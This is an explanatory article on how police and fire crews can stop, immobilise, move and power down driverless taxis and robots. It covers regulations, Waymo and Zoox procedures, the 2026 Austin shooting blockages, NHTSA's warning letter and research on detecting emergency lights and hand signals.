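# How police and first responders can safely disable autonomous robots and vehicles

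## What emergency crews need from a driverless machine

Police officers, firefighters and paramedics, known together as first responders, increasingly work around machines that move in public with nobody aboard to take orders. Most are driverless vehicles, meaning road vehicles with no human driver inside, whether or not they carry passengers. Others are delivery robots and walking robots. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and Britain opened applications for commercial services without a safety driver in spring 2026, under its *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations are not yet in force, and will stand unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned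 object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

Suppose an empty driverless car turns into the fire lane beside a block of flats, bumps over a kerb, and stops across the lane because its software cannot interpret the flashing lights ahead. A police officer is standing at its front bumper, and a fire engine pulls up behind it. Smoke is coming from a third-floor window, and nobody can tell whether the kerb has damaged the battery under the car's floor.

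### Five needs

The people in that lane may need to do any of five things with the car.

- Keep it out. Had the company known about the fire in time, it could have routed the car elsewhere.
- Stop it. A car still rolling towards a hose or a casualty has to halt at once.
- Hold it still. A halted car may set off again when its software finds the way clear. To immobilise a machine is to make it stay still until a person releases it, which is more than a momentary stop.
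- Move it. The engine needs the lane.
- Cut its power. To isolate a machine is to disconnect its electrical power so that it cannot drive or give a shock.

The British government gives much the same list in its guidance on the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*. It asks emergency services to plan for stopping a vehicle from moving after an incident, keeping it out of a secured scene, moving it in an emergency even when it is damaged, recovering it afterwards, and getting trapped people out.

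Draft guidance to the UN rules, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, includes examples of instructions an officer might give a vehicle: pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way or avoid a particular road. An officer can convey all of these with lights, a siren, a spoken message or a sign. But cutting the power requires someone to approach the vehicle with tools, because no signal can make a damaged battery safe.

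### How the needs conflict

An officer standing at the bumper of a driverless car is safest if the car cannot move, but an immobilized car can block a fire engine.

The easiest way to hold one of Waymo's driverless Jaguar taxis still is to open a door. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) states that the car will not drive itself while any door is open, so an officer who opens one can be fairly confident that the car will stay put. But an open door also prevents the company from having the car drive itself out of the lane. To clear the lane, the crew must either move the car by other means or shut the door and step back, which removes the protection just as the car is about to move.

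Cutting the power can make a driverless car harder to move or secure. Waymo's Jaguar has a large high-voltage battery for driving and a 12-volt supply for its controls. The 12-volt supply must be working before anyone can shift into or out of Park, or apply or release the parking brake. If a crew cuts it while the car is in Park, the wheels will probably stay locked. If the car is out of Park, it may roll, and nobody can apply the parking brake. Waymo tells crews always to chock the wheels, and to open the bonnet, boot and doors before disconnecting the 12-volt supply, since the boot latch is electric. For recovery, it recommends a flatbed truck, with the car's electrical system switched on. If a crew cannot reach the company in an emergency, it may use whatever means are appropriate to get the car off the road, though this will probably damage some sensors.

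Keeping cars out of an emergency scene can also conflict with stopping them. An order to leave the area makes sense for a car two streets away, but it would make a car already in the fire lane drive past the hoses.

In the invented scene, the sensible order is probably to keep the car stopped while the officer moves clear, then move it, and cut the power only once it is out of the way. Smoke from under the car's floor would change that order. Waymo's guide repeats Jaguar's instruction to avoid contact with a car whose high-voltage system has been exposed to fire, and to wear full protective equipment. The crew's needs change from minute to minute, so no single "off" control could cover all of these cases.

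### What the driver used to supply

If a person had been driving, the officer would have waved, and the driver would have nodded and reversed out. Companies and regulators have had to find a substitute for each of these steps.

A human driver can nod to show an officer that they have seen them and will wait. With a driverless vehicle, the closest substitute is a phone call to the company operating it. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025) advises responders, before approaching a stopped vehicle, to get the company's confirmation that it will not move. Waymo has staff on duty day and night to give that confirmation, and a code on the vehicle's front side windows connects a responder's own phone to them.

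An officer can learn less from a driverless car's exterior than from a driver's face. Waymo's hazard lights flash when the parking brake is on, when the car has pulled over, and when it has been stationary for a while, so an officer who sees them knows that the car has stopped but has little indication of whether it will stay stopped. To find out, the officer has to go to the driver's side and look for a red "P" on the dashboard or the gear control. In Britain, a pilot vehicle does not need any outside sign that it is driving itself or is able to.

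A driverless vehicle relies on cameras, microphones and software to respond to gestures that a driver would obey. British pilot vehicles must be able to follow directions from anyone authorised to direct traffic, including hand signals, and Waymo says that it designed its cars to respond to "customary first responders instructions". This describes the company's intention, and the next section covers incidents in which cars did not respond. One proposal in the draft UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would count switching off the automated system as an appropriate response if it lets somebody or something else carry out the officer's instruction.

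A driver's physical control of the vehicle is the hardest part to replace. A Waymo Jaguar has a steering wheel, a gear control, a parking brake and a start-stop button, but in autonomous mode an officer cannot operate the gear control or parking brake, or turn the car off with the button. Pressing one of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel opens a call to the company. The officer gives their identity, asks for manual mode and waits for staff to authorise it. Under the British guidance, a responder who takes manual control is liable for the vehicle's movements until they hand it over.

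### The automated driving system and its safe stop

The automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of these systems in the European Union, lists the tasks this includes: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination is not included, so a person can send the car somewhere new without driving it. The law on remote staff depends on this distinction.

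When the system cannot continue driving, it is supposed to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the Commission defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle should stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless there is a severe failure. At that rate, it takes about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

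The car in the fire lane comes close to meeting that definition. It is stopped and stable, and with its hazard lights on it is unlikely to hit anybody. But the definition covers only the risk of a crash, so it doesn't account for a blocked fire engine.

The weakness comes from SAE International, the engineering body whose document J3016 supplies most of this vocabulary. J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the kind of failure and the circumstances at the time. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split the term in two. The "attainable" condition would be the best stop the system can achieve in its present state. The "expected" condition would be the stop a working system should achieve, given the road and the rest of the vehicle.

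On one view, a minimal risk condition must be distinguished from the best stop a system can achieve, because otherwise every system would reach it by definition. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both, because no driver could have done better. If a deer knocks out the sensors and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but it is still a failure to reach a minimal risk condition, because the wheels work and the shoulder is there.

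The argument is a good one, and it gives the right answer in the fire lane, where nothing but the software kept the car from stopping somewhere better. It does not go all the way, though. The "expected" condition is still about crashes, and a wide shoulder that is an excellent place to stop on an ordinary day may be the only route an ambulance has. The proposal also depends on a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which its author admits is tricky to draw. (Is a brake actuator part of the driving system?)

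The new UN rules, which use the term "mitigated risk condition", have the same gap. Companies will have to report when a vehicle fails to reach this condition. In a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the rules do not require a report when a vehicle reaches it in an unsafe place, and do not define an unsafe place. Counts of failed safe stops could therefore miss a car that completed its stop but blocked a fire lane.

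A car in a minimal risk condition can still drive off. Under the European Commission's rules, it may do so once the system's own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, and a police officer at the scene does not have to agree. California has chosen a different rule for commercial vehicles with no manual controls. Under the final text of a 2026 law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), their remote staff must be able to turn the vehicle off and have it remain stationary until an emergency official directs otherwise. That requirement takes effect in July 2028.

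### Remote assistants and remote drivers

The officer who rings the company may suppose that the person who answers can drive the car. Usually that person cannot.

A remote assistant is a company employee elsewhere who advises the vehicle or gives it new goals but does not steer it. The industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) describes the job as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle in real time. In an example from the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a car has to pass an obstruction. A remote driver would drive it round, while a remote assistant would send instructions and the car would carry out the manoeuvre itself.

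In the fire lane, a remote assistant might mark a spot twenty metres ahead and ask the car to go there. The car must still find its own path, and it may stay where it is if its software treats the officer and the hoses as obstacles. A remote driver could steer around them if the video link is good enough. European rules allow only remote assistance. The European Commission says that a "remote intervention operator" shall not drive the vehicle but, once it has reached a minimal risk condition, may ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace.

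It is not fully settled whether a remote assistant can stop a moving car. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of the California bill as it stood in June 2026, describes a remote assistant who can, among other things, alert the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Even then, the system carries out the stop in its own way, and only after a call has gone through. The UN's working group used both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" but could not agree on definitions. A later proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, was to explain that the two terms mean the same thing.

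Job titles add to the confusion. At Waymo, the Remote Assistance team supports the car, the Event Response team talks to the responder, and a Roadside Assistance crew comes to move the vehicle. California's lawmakers call a member of the roadside crew a local incident technician. An officer may need all three teams and should ask which one they are talking to.

### Which machines

Most of the guidance concerns robotaxis, but the five needs also apply to other machines. The Texas Department of Transportation uses one traffic-stop procedure for driverless taxis, driverless trucks and delivery robots that travel in the roadway. However, a patrol car that can block a taxi will do little to stop an articulated truck.

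Many small delivery robots that use the pavement are light enough for two people to drag aside. But they have no cabin, so there is no door to open and no steering wheel with a call button.

The European rules described above apply to motor vehicles for passengers or goods, so they define no minimal risk condition for legged and humanoid robots. Cutting the drive to a car on level ground leaves it stationary, but a humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If someone cuts the power while it is standing, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A machine's safe state is the condition in which it poses the least danger once stopped. This might be parked with the wheels chocked for a taxi and sitting on the ground for a humanoid.

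## The record of driverless vehicles obstructing emergency crews

Most of the public record comes from emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department wrote up its encounters with driverless taxis in 2023, and Austin began keeping a log that year. Crews in both cities complained of vehicles that drove into emergency scenes, froze in the crews' path or ignored an officer directing traffic. San Francisco's crews also found vehicles blocking fire stations.

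### What the vehicles did

A driverless car that enters a fire scene can end up on top of a hose. In February 2023, an empty Waymo crept towards a hose that firefighters had just filled at a large blaze near Golden Gate Park in San Francisco. A police officer decided to light a flare to keep the car from driving over it. According to Kerr, in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*, the police got the car into park and waited for Waymo to collect it. In October 2025, a Waymo in Austin entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and stayed stuck there after the hose filled with pressurised water, fire department battalion chief Matt Holmes told a council meeting covered by The Austin Chronicle.

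Other driverless cars have stopped in the path of emergency crews. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* examines a disputed San Francisco case in which two taxis from Cruise, then part of General Motors, stalled one behind the other while an ambulance had a patient to take to hospital. The rear car did not move for more than six minutes. Other traffic passed on the right, and Cruise argued that the ambulance could have done the same, though the lane may have been too narrow for it. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that in June 2026 a police officer had to move a Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

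Blocked fire stations are the least documented of the failures. San Francisco officials listed them as a category but gave no separate count. A blocked driveway could trap an engine inside the station, whereas an ambulance already on the road can try another street.

The longest-running complaint is that driverless vehicles ignore police officers directing traffic. Police in Austin noticed in July 2023 that the vehicles were struggling with human traffic control, and Lieutenant William White told the council in April 2026 that the vehicles still obeyed traffic lights more reliably than officers. In September 2023, five Cruise cars got stuck at an Austin junction that was closed to let a concert crowd leave. After a call to the company, staff at the scene were able to steer them out by hand. "Not fast, but it worked," the fire department wrote in a report quoted in Axios' *Austin emergency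 officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023). Four days earlier, after a collision, Cruise's own employees had failed to switch one of its cars to manual mode, and a tow truck had to come. Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, described a San Francisco video, published in November, of a Waymo trying to get around police cars that were deliberately holding traffic back.

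San Francisco's complaints peaked in August 2023, in the week California's transport regulator was due to decide whether to allow more driverless taxis. The fire department had tracked 55 incidents in six months. Its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said that five of them had happened in the past week, and officers had smashed windows to disable some cars. Cruise replied that its cars had driven more than three million miles safely and that most of that driving went unnoticed. These figures are out of date because Cruise no longer runs taxis and Waymo's fleet is now far larger.

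### The Austin shooting of 1 March 2026

A gunman opened fire near Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, killing three people and injuring 15. The gunman also died. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. Police and paramedics arrived within 57 seconds, according to the police chief, Lisa Davis, in Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

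About eight minutes later, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger reached a blocked road and began a U-turn on Nueces Street. It stopped sideways across the street with an ambulance behind it. Waymo said the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby officer," according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on video blocking responding ambulance*.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) timed the episode from a bystander's nearly two-minute video. An officer arrived about 30 seconds in and scanned the code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff. It took about 30 more seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute, with the staff on the line, to disengage the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

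Other accounts range from "about a minute", in Axios' *Waymo will skip public meeting on ambulance-blocking robotaxi* (2026), to the "few minutes" that police described to the council. The street was most likely blocked for two to three minutes. The ambulance's delay is less certain because it took another route, and none of these accounts records how long the detour took.

Robert Luckritz, the chief of Austin's emergency medical service, noted that more than 20 units had responded and said of the delay, "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes", Fox News reported. A spokesperson for the service told The Texas Tribune that there was no "significant impact to patient care". The service is assessing itself, but its conclusion is plausible because other crews were already at the scene when the ambulance got stuck. The same delay could matter much more if the blocked ambulance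 were the only one on its way to a cardiac arrest. Nicholson warned in 2023 that a fire can double in size in one minute. At that rate, it would grow to eight times its size during a three-minute delay.

A second obstruction came a few minutes after the first and got much less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. Four or five Waymos then lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances began to back up behind them. Holmes told the council that police and firefighters tried unsuccessfully "for several minutes" to wave the cars south with hand signals, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

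This delay was probably longer than the one in the video, and it held up more than one ambulance. The Chronicle reported the city's assurance that patient care had not suffered, but that assurance was about the first blockage, the one filmed on Nueces Street. It is therefore less clear whether this delay harmed patients.

The cars were also inside an area the city expected them to avoid. Austin's dispatch system automatically emails the companies about emergencies, and the city expects them to keep their vehicles 1,000 feet away for an hour, Bray explained to a city commission (*Autonomous Vehicle Update*, 2025). Council member Paige Ellis said the area was closed to the cars about half an hour after the message. Waymo replied that it had set initial zones as soon as it learned of the incident and enlarged them as the city sent more information (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo did not follow emergency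 traffic enforcement, officials say*). Both statements could be true if Waymo set a small zone early and the full one late. An emergency medical commander told the council that the zone was much smaller than the city expected.

Waymo declined to attend that council meeting, on 29 April. It said it had already briefed five council offices and more than 15 city officials, giving them a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event, along with planned improvements. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders*, council member Zo Qadri said the city had no written or verbal commitment from Waymo to adopt the solutions city staff had outlined.

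### From "backsliding" to a federal warning

That spring, officials from Austin and San Francisco raised their complaints in a private meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). WIRED reported part of the discussion, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarised it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said responders were seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon."

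Carroll is an official with a close view of the problem, but no published series of counts supports the remark. It is still plausible, because Austin's school district had a comparable experience with a different fault. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses there, and the violations continued after the company updated its software in November 2025. By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets. Its assistant police chief observed that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket.

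On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) sent an open letter to all developers of driverless systems. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of interference over several months. Vehicles had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system whose design cannot cope with a situation even though nothing has broken down. He also rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

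In its letter, NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by the end of July at which developers would present their solutions. It set no deadline for those solutions to work, although TNW's headline described a demand that companies fix the problem by the end of July. NHTSA also set no specific penalty, but Morrison wrote that the agency would use its enforcement powers against developers who left significant safety concerns unaddressed. Because developers were to respond in meetings, the letter did not require them to put anything on the public record.

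NHTSA was already working on binding rules. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the announcement that accompanied the letter, mentions new national performance standards for driverless vehicles, then at an early stage. In September the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), which represents more than 100 North American cities and transit agencies, was still pressing for more. Its *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) asked NHTSA to update its guidance to address problems including crews' inability to move driverless vehicles quickly from emergency scenes.

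### Counts without a denominator

None of these complaints comes with a rate. The raw counts are also hard to compare, because each covers something different.

| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 600 | From the start of driverless service in San Francisco to August 2023 | Incidents of all kinds reported to the city |
| About 50 | 2023, to early August | Written reports of interference by San Francisco's fire department |
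| 230, later 248 | Austin, from 2023 to spring 2026 | Collisions, near misses, blocked traffic, ignored officers and other hazards |
| At least 6 | To March 2026 | Emergencies in which a responder had to take control of a Waymo |

The first two figures come from *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by San Francisco officials. Forbes later obtained more than 60 of the fire department's reports for 2023. Understanding AI judged some of these fairly innocuous, such as cars that drove through a fire scene without getting seriously in the way. The last figure comes from TechCrunch, as reported by TNW. It is the smallest and probably the most reliable, because it is hard to dispute whether an officer got into a car and drove it away.

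The City of Austin says that staff compile Austin's log from other departments' reports and residents' calls to the city's helpline. They do not validate the entries, and they leave out anything that appears only on social media. The log could therefore include trivial or mistaken reports and miss serious ones.

Whether a blockage counts also depends on the time threshold. California's new penalty for companies applies when a vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The blockage on Nueces Street lasted less than three minutes, so it would not count under that threshold.

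Companies are in a much better position than cities to count how often driverless cars obstruct emergency crews. In 2023, San Francisco officials complained that neither Cruise nor Waymo disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded a crew. Cruise had given NHTSA information about its vehicle retrieval and response times, but the public copy was redacted. California's regulators collected no data on how often these incidents occurred. NHTSA requires companies to report collisions, but that requirement doesn't cover a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

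Dividing the 230 entries in Austin's log by Waymo's mileage there gives an almost meaningless rate. Waymo said in March 2026 that it had driven more than six million driverless miles in the city, which works out to about 38 entries per million miles. But the entries cover every company since 2023, while the miles are Waymo's alone, and many of the entries presumably had nothing to do with an emergency.

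Incidents per mile is a poor measure because a taxi can drive many miles without meeting a fire engine on a call. A more useful figure would be the share of encounters with emergency crews in which somebody had to intervene, along with how long each intervention took. This figure would also help test the claim that the cars are getting worse. Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles in six cities in March 2026, and by August it was deploying in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A fleet growing that fast could have more incidents every month even if each car were improving.

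The record also lacks a comparison with human drivers, who block fire engines too. San Francisco's officials noted that a California driver who fails to yield to a fire engine faces a $490 fine and a point on their licence, but they did not say how often drivers fail to yield. NHTSA's letter mentions fines and even jail for human drivers who impede crews, also without a count. Crews probably don't report a driver who hesitates for ten seconds and then pulls over, so even a diligent fire department would have little data to compare.

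Current evidence does not show whether a driverless car is more likely than a human driver to get in an emergency crew's way. There is better evidence that a driverless car is harder to move once it is in the way. San Francisco officials said that eye contact, gestures and a few words at the scene were much faster than the companies' substitutes, which could involve a remote adviser, customer service and field staff. An officer directing traffic cannot safely leave the junction to talk to a remote adviser about one car. In Austin, a trained officer followed Waymo's procedure without any obvious mistake, and it still took about a minute and a half.

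### Why a low crash rate does not settle the question

Waymo answers its critics mainly by citing its safety record. The company told FOX 7 that its cars in Austin had been in 80% fewer injury crashes than other drivers. It also cites its training. Waymo's *First Responders* lists more than 8,500 people trained in person at over 75 agencies, up from about 2,500 in mid-2023. San Francisco officials objected in 2023 that the training did not address the problems crews were having, and that separate courses for each company were a burden.

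The crash figures deserve to be taken seriously because each injury crash avoided also means one fewer ambulance call. Driverless taxis can reduce serious crashes and still create problems for emergency crews, and they may well spare emergency services more work than they cause. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarised a CNN investigation that covered both Waymo's data on serious crashes and the new problems its cars were creating for emergency crews.

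Crash rates don't show how driverless taxis behave around ambulances. A taxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything isn't counted, even if the patient dies because of the delay. Emergencies also make up so little of a taxi's driving that it could fail in all of them with little effect on its average. Kevin Mullin, a California congressman who proposed a bill on coordination with emergency services in July 2026, called the technology "remarkable in normal conditions" but said he worried about abnormal ones, KQED reported. He announced the bill after a string of traffic jams involving Waymos, including one during that month's Independence Day celebrations.

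Some of the caution that prevents crashes may also cause obstructions, as with the imagined car in the fire lane. On Nueces Street, a Waymo stopped to yield and ended up sideways in front of an ambulance. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through" new and uncertain situations, and that machine learning performs worst in them.

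An average also doesn't show how failures cluster. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, so if one freezes at a junction, the next will probably find a way round. But cars from one company run much the same software, so whatever stops one is likely to stop the next. That may be why five Cruise cars were stuck at the closed junction in 2023, and four or five Waymos in front of the ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe.

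## Keeping driverless vehicles out of emergency scenes

Many of the cars in San Francisco's and Austin's records would not have delayed anyone if they had taken another street. A car can recognise an emergency and drive around it, or an official can tell the company where the emergency is so that it routes its cars elsewhere. On-board detection works only if the software correctly interprets what is in front of the car, while an official's order requires someone at a busy scene to find time to send it.

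### From sensors to a decision

Driverless vehicles can use cameras, lidar and microphones to detect emergency scenes. Cameras pick up colour and shape, so they can distinguish a red flashing light from a white one. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It works in the dark and registers a parked fire engine as a solid object whether or not its lights are on, but it gives little indication of what the engine is doing there. Microphones can pick up a siren from round a corner, before any camera can see the ambulance, although echoes off buildings can make the siren's direction hard to judge.

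The software then has to label what the sensors pick up (a siren, a cone, a flare, smoke, a raised palm) and choose the right manoeuvre. The car should pull over for an ambulance coming up behind, take another route if a fire engine is parked across the road, and stay put if an officer raises a palm, even if the traffic light is green. A wrong label can produce a manoeuvre that would be right elsewhere, such as pulling over at the edge of a fire, which leaves the car parked in the scene.

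Waymo says its cars are designed to identify first responders, emergency vehicles and temporary traffic controls by their appearance and by features such as sirens and lights. The cars should yield to emergency vehicles, moving or stationary, whatever direction those vehicles are heading. If a police car behind flashes its lights, the Waymo should pull over at a safe place and stay there for the whole stop. Waymo staff can roll down the windows to talk to the officer and confirm that the car may go.

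The guide gives no success rates for any of this. Austin's police have complained since 2023 that driverless cars have trouble responding to officers' signals. The cars could respond correctly to most officers and still fail often enough to be a nuisance, but without success rates, outsiders cannot tell how far they fall short of the design.

A car can also recognise a closure and drive into it anyway. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area during construction. According to the company's explanation, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better cameras would not stop a car that detects the cones but gives priority to avoiding something else.

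Waymo paused freeway driving in several cities that month, but the problem came back. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Three Waymos had entered a construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars forming a blockade on Interstate 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. To return to the freeways, it must give the department evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If the department publishes that evidence, outsiders may finally learn how often the cars recognize them.

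### Flashing lights can hide a vehicle from a camera

Emergency lights help people notice a vehicle, but they can make it harder for software to detect. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds in an image and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The driving software ignores anything that scores below a set threshold.

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. They had fitted the Honda with red and blue emergency lights, which stayed off for the first 15 seconds and flashed for the rest. They ran four widely used object detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car held steady above 0.9. Once the lights were flashing, the scores fluctuated, and those of three detectors sometimes dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the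 score fell from 0.98 to 0.03. With a detection threshold of 0.5, those three detectors would miss the Honda in some frames and detect it in others.

The cause is flare, stray light scattering inside the lens. Each flash changes the balance of bright and dark tones in the image, which makes the detector less reliable, mainly in the dark. Tracking software, which links an object from one frame to the next, did not solve the problem. Existing methods of removing flare made the pictures look better but did not improve detection much, and they ran too slowly for driving.

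Feldman and colleagues had more success when they ran a second detector, trained on images of emergency lights, alongside the original. For two of the original detectors, this pairing raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower end of the confidence range by 0.33, and it processed 30 to 50 frames a second.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to robotaxis. The research began with 16 crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, and investigators had already identified driver distraction as the main cause. The researchers had no access to Tesla's or Waymo's detectors and used general-purpose open-source ones instead. A robotaxi with lidar should also keep detecting a parked fire engine when its cameras lose it.

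But lidar mostly keeps the car from hitting the fire engine. If the cameras fail to detect the flashing lights, the car may register a large stationary object without identifying it as an emergency vehicle at work. The car is then likely to drive round it, which at a fire could mean driving over the hoses.

### Reading an officer's hands

Hand signals are harder for a vehicle to recognise than flashing lights because they unfold over a second or two and may be meant for somebody else. Researchers often test gesture recognition on short clips, each trimmed to a single gesture. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), which presents a system for recognising Chinese traffic police signals, explains that a moving car has a harder task because it receives continuous video and has to decide from the frames it already has. The car must also avoid switching back and forth between commands as the officer's arm moves,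 since an arm rising to signal "stop" may briefly look like "turn".

A car that misses an officer's stop signal could kill the officer, so *RSC-GestureNet* is designed to delay a decision when its confidence is low. This makes sense at an ordinary junction, but a car that waits for a clearer signal in front of a queue of ambulances holds them up, which is what crews complain about. A cautious gesture recogniser therefore needs a fallback, such as a quick call to a remote assistant.

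A system that is highly accurate on clean footage can still fail in poor conditions, so the same project built a deliberately degraded version of its test data and a separate check for low light and motion blur. Tests like these matter most because officers often direct traffic at night, in rain or beside flashing lights.

There is little public data for training vehicles to recognize traffic police gestures. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, found only one public collection. It consists of 21 videos of people imitating eight Chinese signals, some of them indoors. The labels start later than the gestures, which may teach a system to respond late. Another public benchmark, CTPGesture, has since come into use, but it also covers Chinese signals. A system trained only on Chinese signals would probably need retraining before it could follow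 an officer in Austin.

General-purpose models that describe images in words might get around the shortage, because they need no special training on gestures. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, 2025) tested several on traffic gestures. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, ranged from 0.14 to 0.39 out of a possible 1. A baseline that used an expert's written descriptions of the gestures reached 0.70. Bossen concluded that none of the models was accurate and robust enough to trust.

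Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. The expert baseline is less likely to become outdated. Even when a specialist described the movements, the score was well below 1, so some of the difficulty may come from putting gestures into words at all.

None of these experiments tested a robotaxi. Robotaxi companies have footage from many millions of miles of driving and may have much better recognisers than academics can build from 21 videos. The public evidence about the cars themselves is not encouraging, and it comes mainly from officers who have stood in front of them.

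### The Zoox at the fire

The best-documented failure to recognise a fire scene involved Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars came upon heavy smoke in a street. Firefighters were working behind the smoke and had not yet put out any cones. *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*, published by The Next Web, places the incident in Las Vegas.

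Zoox gave its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the form a manufacturer files to declare a safety defect. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee, whom Zoox calls a "teleguidance tactician", then guided it in reverse. The crew placed cones across two of the three through-lanes only after that. Zoox identified no injuries.

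The car's software responded too late to the smoke, which was almost the only warning available. There were no cones, and the smoke hid the scene itself. Most human drivers would have treated the smoke as a reason to slow down. Software cannot brake for every cloud, because exhaust and steam are common on city streets, so its designers have to decide how much smoke should make the car brake.

Zoox told NHTSA about the incident on 25 June, and its safety committee decided on 7 July to issue a recall, in the same week as the agency's warning letter to developers. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported the announcement on 17 July. The recall covered all 105 cars running software released since 23 April. No car had to go to a workshop, because Zoox owns the whole fleet and had sent out new software on 15 July, 25 days after the incident.

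Zoox repaired its whole fleet in under four weeks, which is a real advantage over retraining thousands of human drivers. It is unclear how good the repair is, because the NHTSA form does not cover why the software missed the smoke or how Zoox tested the update. The update's scope is also unclear. Zoox wrote that it improves responses to smoke, including at "active EV scenes". Carscoops' *Firefighters Had To Cone Off The Fire* took this to mean fires in electric vehicles, though "emergency vehicle" fits the context better.

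Zoox also reported that a review had found no similar event, but this is only mildly reassuring because a fleet of 105 cars probably encounters thick smoke very rarely. The one failure could have come in a hundred encounters or in only two.

While its engineers worked on the update, Zoox strengthened what it called its operational measures for avoiding active fires, so for a while it relied on keeping its cars away from fires rather than on the cars' ability to recognise them. Emergency officials in California had just gained a way to demand that companies keep their cars away.

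### One message, from officer to car

An emergency geofencing message is an official's order to a company to make its vehicles leave or avoid a stated area. A geofence is a boundary drawn on a digital map. Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which came into operation on 1 July 2026, gives these messages legal force. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, police officers, other first responders and dispatchers are among those who may send one. They may use any commonly available means of communication and may identify the place by an address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary method. The message must also state how long the order will initially last.

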